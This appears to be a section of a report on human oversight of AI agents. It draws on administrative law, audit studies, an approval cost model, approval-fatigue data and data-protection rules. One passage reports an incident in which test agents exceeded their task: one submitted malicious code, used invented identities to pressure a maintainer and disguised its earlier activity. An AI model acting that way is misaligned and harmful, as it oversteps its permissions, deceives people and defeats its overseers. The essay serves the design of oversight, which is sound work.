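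### Would the same conditions hold for AI agents?

Where review changed conduct, the people under review usually knew about it in advance and had something to lose. Village heads faced their neighbours at a public meeting and sometimes an election, and Brazilian mayors feared prosecution. An AI agent has no professional reputation to protect, so only the people and companies behind it have something to lose. The workshop's owner could tell the purchasing manager in February that the accountant will check a sample of March's orders, which would give the manager a reason to tighten the agent's instructions before anything goes wrong. However, a complaint from one workshop will hardly affect the reputation of the agent's developer.

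The threat of an audit would probably achieve less at the firm than it did in Indonesia, where much of what it prevented was deliberate and officials could stop it themselves. A purchasing manager can respond only by correcting weaknesses they already know about or can discover. The audits in Brazil reduced corruption but not mismanagement, which suggests that the firm would gain more from finding and correcting faults than from threatening its staff.

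Corrections depend on the findings reaching someone who can change the general practice. Some US agencies turned court rulings into guidance and training, whereas the Australian government treated each tribunal ruling as a separate loss. This condition should be easier to meet with AI agents, because a single change to an agent's instructions can reach every copy, but someone must still be required to make that change. The firm could require a written answer within two weeks of every reversed order, stating what caused the fault, which other orders it affected and what has changed. The deadline could help prevent delays like the fifteen-year wait for the air-pollution rules.

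Reviewers also need a measure that the people under review don't control. Olken could show that the audits worked because engineers had dug into the roads, while the Board of Veterans' Appeals was in effect assessing its own work. A workshop could ask an experienced buyer from outside the firm to price a sample of past orders independently. The increase in jobs for relatives shows why reviewers should vary what they check. If they look only at prices, the manager may adjust the agent until it buys the cheapest parts regardless of how long they last.

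Comparing identical copies of an agent can miss the errors they share, a difficulty that human institutions rarely have. Researchers discovered how inconsistent American asylum decisions were by comparing officials who handled similar cases. But if a hundred workshops run the same agent on similar data, all hundred copies may overestimate how much fluid a leaking machine needs, and a reviewer who compares their orders will find that they agree. To expose such an error, the firm needs a different model or a person to make some of the same decisions. Because the copies are identical, though, a fault found in one workshop is a strong reason to check the other 99 at once. In Brazil, learning from a neighbour's audit depended on mayors hearing about it in the local media.

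Agents also make far more decisions. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes about 3.65 million a year, roughly twelve times the number of final decisions that the American immigration authorities make. If people reviewed the same share of its actions as appeals courts review of immigration decisions, they would examine about 170 a day, which would take about eleven hours at nearly four minutes each. In Indonesia, audits worked when every village was certain to face one. No firm could guarantee a review of every action an agent takes, but it could guarantee an audit of each workshop or each month, with a random sample of actions reviewed in every audit.

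A large firm could test this by copying Olken's experiment. It would choose some of its workshops at random, tell their managers that an outsider will audit the agent's orders every month, and check the other workshops only occasionally. After six months, independent buyers would judge a sample of orders from both groups without knowing which group each order came from. The firm would have to prevent the two groups from influencing each other. Olken worried that villages would react to audits nearby, so he assigned whole subdistricts to be audited or not. With AI agents, a correction made after one audit could reach every workshop the same day, so the firm would have to hold back minor corrections until the trial ended, and stop the trial if an audit found a fault too serious to leave in place.

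## When must a person approve the action beforehand?

An audit may improve an agent's later decisions, but it cannot help someone who has already lost their home because of a wrong one. Under administrative law, courts review most government decisions afterwards, but to prevent such harm, they require a hearing before some decisions and postpone others until a judge can review them.

### When a later hearing is too late

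The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments and let them object in writing to a senior official. They could appear at a hearing and question the witnesses against them only after the payments had stopped. Anyone who won at the hearing received all the money the city had wrongly withheld.

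The justices held that the city had to offer a hearing first. A mistake could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and back pay cannot make up for weeks without food. People who are struggling to eat are also less able to fight the decision, so the mistake is less likely to be corrected.

The justices accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later, for example when they seize food that is unfit to eat. In such cases, waiting would cause harm. A purchasing agent that notices a stranger using the firm's payment card should likewise block the card immediately and let the manager review the decision afterwards.

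Six years later the Supreme Court declined to extend the rule to disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped before he could have an oral hearing. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighed three factors on the Court's behalf:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
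- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Powell concluded that a later hearing was enough. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so he expected most recipients to have more to fall back on than people on welfare. An official can judge medical reports on paper more easily than a dispute about who is telling the truth. Eldridge had already had a chance to reply in writing, and would get full back pay if he won. Earlier hearings for everyone would cost money that the programme might otherwise spend on people who deserved it.

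The delay is the weakest part of this reasoning. A final decision took more than a year, and Powell admitted that the hardship could be significant. The agency's error rate was also unknown. The parties' reversal rates ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The US Supreme Court treated these figures with caution, partly because people could submit new evidence when they appealed.

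Courts can also postpone a decision while they review it, which lawyers call a stay. The United States Code's *Relief pending review* (2009) lets a court do this as far as necessary "to prevent irreparable injury". In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US Supreme Court said that judges should give the most weight to how likely the applicant is to win and whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without a stay. They should also consider whether a stay would harm others and what the public interest requires.

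Jean Marc Nken wanted to stay in the United States while a court reviewed the order deporting him to Cameroon. The Supreme Court held that deportation is a serious burden but not automatically irreparable, because people who win their cases from abroad can return and regain their status. In 2012 the Justice Department told the Court that the process for returning people might not have been as reliable as the government had implied. A manager could make the same mistake by treating an agent's purchase as reversible because the supplier's website promises refunds.

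### What is a person's approval worth?

Powell's factors can be turned into a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that an action is bad and H the harm it would do. If a person approves every action beforehand and stops a share k of the bad ones, the expected harm per action is p × H × (1 − k). If the firm relies on later review instead, reviewers examine a share q of the actions, detect a share d of the faults in them, and undo a share v of the harm. The expected harm is then p × H × (1 − qdv). Prior approval is worth having when the difference exceeds C, its extra cost per action:

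p × H × (k − qdv) > C.

Suppose that 0.1% of the workshop agent's orders are bad and that approvers would stop half of them. Suppose also that later reviewers examine 5% of orders, detect 60% of the bad ones among them and undo 90% of the harm from those they detect. If a bad order does 5,000 euros of harm, approval is worth about 2.37 euros per order, which pays for about three and a half minutes of a manager's time at 40 euros an hour. If it does 500 euros of harm, approval is worth about 0.24 euros per order, which pays for about 21 seconds.

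These figures assume that approval replaces later review. If the firm keeps both, approving the larger orders is worth slightly more, about 2.43 euros, because reviewers can still undo some of the harm afterwards.

H should include harm to other people. In *Goldberg*, the court considered the recipients' hunger as well as the city's budget. Similarly, if the agent cancels an order that a small supplier has begun making, H should include the supplier's 2,000-euro loss, even if the firm will never have to pay it.

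The formula also implies that being able to undo an order is a good reason to skip approval only if somebody is likely to notice the fault in time. This qualifies the common advice to require approval for irreversible actions and review reversible ones later. With the figures above, making the larger orders completely irreversible raises the value of approval only from 2.37 to 2.50 euros, because reviewers who examine 5% of orders would have missed most of the faults anyway. If they examined every order, later review would prevent 54% of the harm from reversible orders, more than the 50% that approvers would stop.

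The calculation leaves out good orders that approvers block by mistake. If they block 1% of good orders and each blocked order costs the firm 50 euros, these mistakes cost about 0.50 euros per order, twice what approval gains on the smaller orders. Averages can also make a disastrous loss look small. A firm that could not survive a particular loss should require approval for any action that might cause it, even if approval costs more than it saves on average.

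### How many dangerous actions do approvers stop?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. The 97% approval rate for the company's coding agent is weak evidence of this, since most of the requests were probably harmless. A better test is whether people refuse the requests they should refuse.

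Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

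Anthropic sells the product with the automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than engineers protecting their own company's database. But many real users avoid permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

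The table applies these results to the workshop, keeping the other figures the same. People may be better or worse at judging orders than commands, so the table shows only how much depends on k.

| Share of bad orders stopped | Value per order if harm is 5,000 euros | Value per order if harm is 500 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (assumed above) | 2.37 euros | 0.24 euros |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.55 euros | 0.05 euros |
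| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | 0.12 euros | 0.01 euros |
| 89% (automated check) | 4.32 euros | 0.43 euros |

At 5%, approving a larger order would be worth about ten seconds of the manager's time, which is too little to check a 5,000-euro order properly.

Because reviewers tire as requests increase, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling reviewers' attention as a limited budget, but it does not test the model on people. Suppose the workshop's agent places 300 orders a day, three of them bad, and two of the bad ones are among the 20 that look riskiest. A manager who reviews only those 20 and stops half of the bad orders among them prevents one bad order a day, while a manager who reviews all 300 and stops 5% of the bad orders prevents about one a week.

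Approving an agent's work may also make people worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who stop doing a task themselves lose the skills they need to check it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for the rare moments when they have to take over as the system becomes more capable. A purchasing manager who hasn't compared suppliers for two years may no longer recognise a bad price.

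Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers training agents on users' approvals. Tired users may approve whatever is easy to skim, so training could teach agents to write confident, simplified summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not measure it. Much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation or from users' self-reports, so it is unclear how quickly people who approve agents' actions lose their skills.

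### A refusal that prevented harm

People do sometimes stop an agent in time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had access to the open internet. It had arranged for the developers' misuse filters to be switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

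AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff then ended every run within an hour. Ending the runs limited what the agents could do next, but if the project had accepted the code on 25 July, other people might already have installed it.

The maintainer was in a very different position from someone clicking through permission requests. The code could have no effect until a person accepted it, and the maintainer knew the project and had no stake in whether the agent finished its task. *Goldberg* similarly requires that the official who holds the hearing took no part in the original decision, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's output not benefit from it.

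Refusing an agent once gives little protection if it keeps trying. When the agent met resistance, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another identity. If a maintainer has a 90% chance of spotting each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). AISI concluded that several cases had been close calls that depended on human vigilance. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

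### Asking for approval less often

The obvious response to approval fatigue is to ask people to approve only the decisions that need their attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying what an agent may do without consent. The workshop could let its agent reorder familiar supplies but require approval for a first order from a new supplier, a contract that renews automatically, or any deletion of records. Spending limits should apply to the total paid to each supplier in a week, because the agent could avoid a per-order limit by splitting orders.

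The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes one possible default for its coding agent. In automated runs where no one has chosen a permission mode, the software refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has already allowed it, for example through a standing rule. The agent may then leave work unfinished overnight, but it cannot go ahead with an action just because nobody answered.

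Approving a batch of related actions takes less time per action and lets the approver see how they fit together. In the illustration, approval was worth 0.24 euros for an order that could do 500 euros of harm, which is too little to pay for a proper look. But a weekly list of 40 such orders would justify about 14 minutes of reviewing, provided the manager still stopped half of the bad ones. The manager might also notice duplicate orders that look sensible separately. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a single command, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

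Another option is to delay the action, as a court does when it grants a stay. Holding the workshop's orders until five in the afternoon, for example, would raise v in the formula from 90% to nearly 100%. But if the manager still looks at 5% of the orders, later review would prevent only 3% of the harm instead of 2.7%. A delay is useful mainly when it gives someone time to look at many more orders, or at the riskiest ones.

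Firms can also let software make the first check. Anthropic's automated check blocks actions it classifies as risky, and the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his own coding but, when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, checks each review himself. He is in effect applying the first of Powell's factors, since a mistake there would affect someone else.

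People who approve only rare and important actions still need practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these approvers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks, and rotate between duties. The workshop's manager could place a few orders by hand each month. A firm can watch for warning signs, such as approvals that get faster as orders become more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the data to judge staff. Some users dislike designs that slow them down, even when those designs make them less likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

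### What laws require

Laws differ on whether a person must be involved before an automated decision takes effect. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, published online by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. It requires confirmation before action in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum. These duties will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

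Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as refusing a loan. *UK data reforms unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes the UK version as largely prohibiting such decisions when no person is meaningfully involved. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the first two, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result, so even this rule sometimes relies on people challenging decisions afterwards.

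Britain has since moved further in that direction with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes as replacing "ban-with-exceptions" with "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to let software alone make significant decisions about people, provided they tell those people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes that decisions using sensitive data, such as health records, still need a specific legal basis.

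Reviewing a decision only after someone objects resembles the procedure New York defended in *Goldberg*, where the hearing came after the decision. It may be adequate for a refused credit card, which the applicant can live without for a few weeks. It is much riskier when software stops someone's only income. It also protects only people who know how to object and have time to do so.

Canada's federal government comes closest to the test above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess a system's impact before they put it into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns the system one of four impact levels, based partly on how long its decisions last and whether they are reversible. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers systems that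 only assist an official, so a department cannot avoid it just by having an official sign off at the end.

A rule that requires a person's involvement must define what counts as involvement. The British Act's section on *Automated decision-making* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A review a week later would not count as involvement in taking the decision, but it is less clear whether a two-second approval would count as meaningful.

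The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a stricter view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the time before an output takes effect as the critical window for intervention, but warns that simply including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. Staff may lack the authority to overrule a system, or fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. The EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one if staff accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. A deployer could test its approvers by planting bad orders among the requests and measuring the share they stop, but none of these laws sets a minimum.
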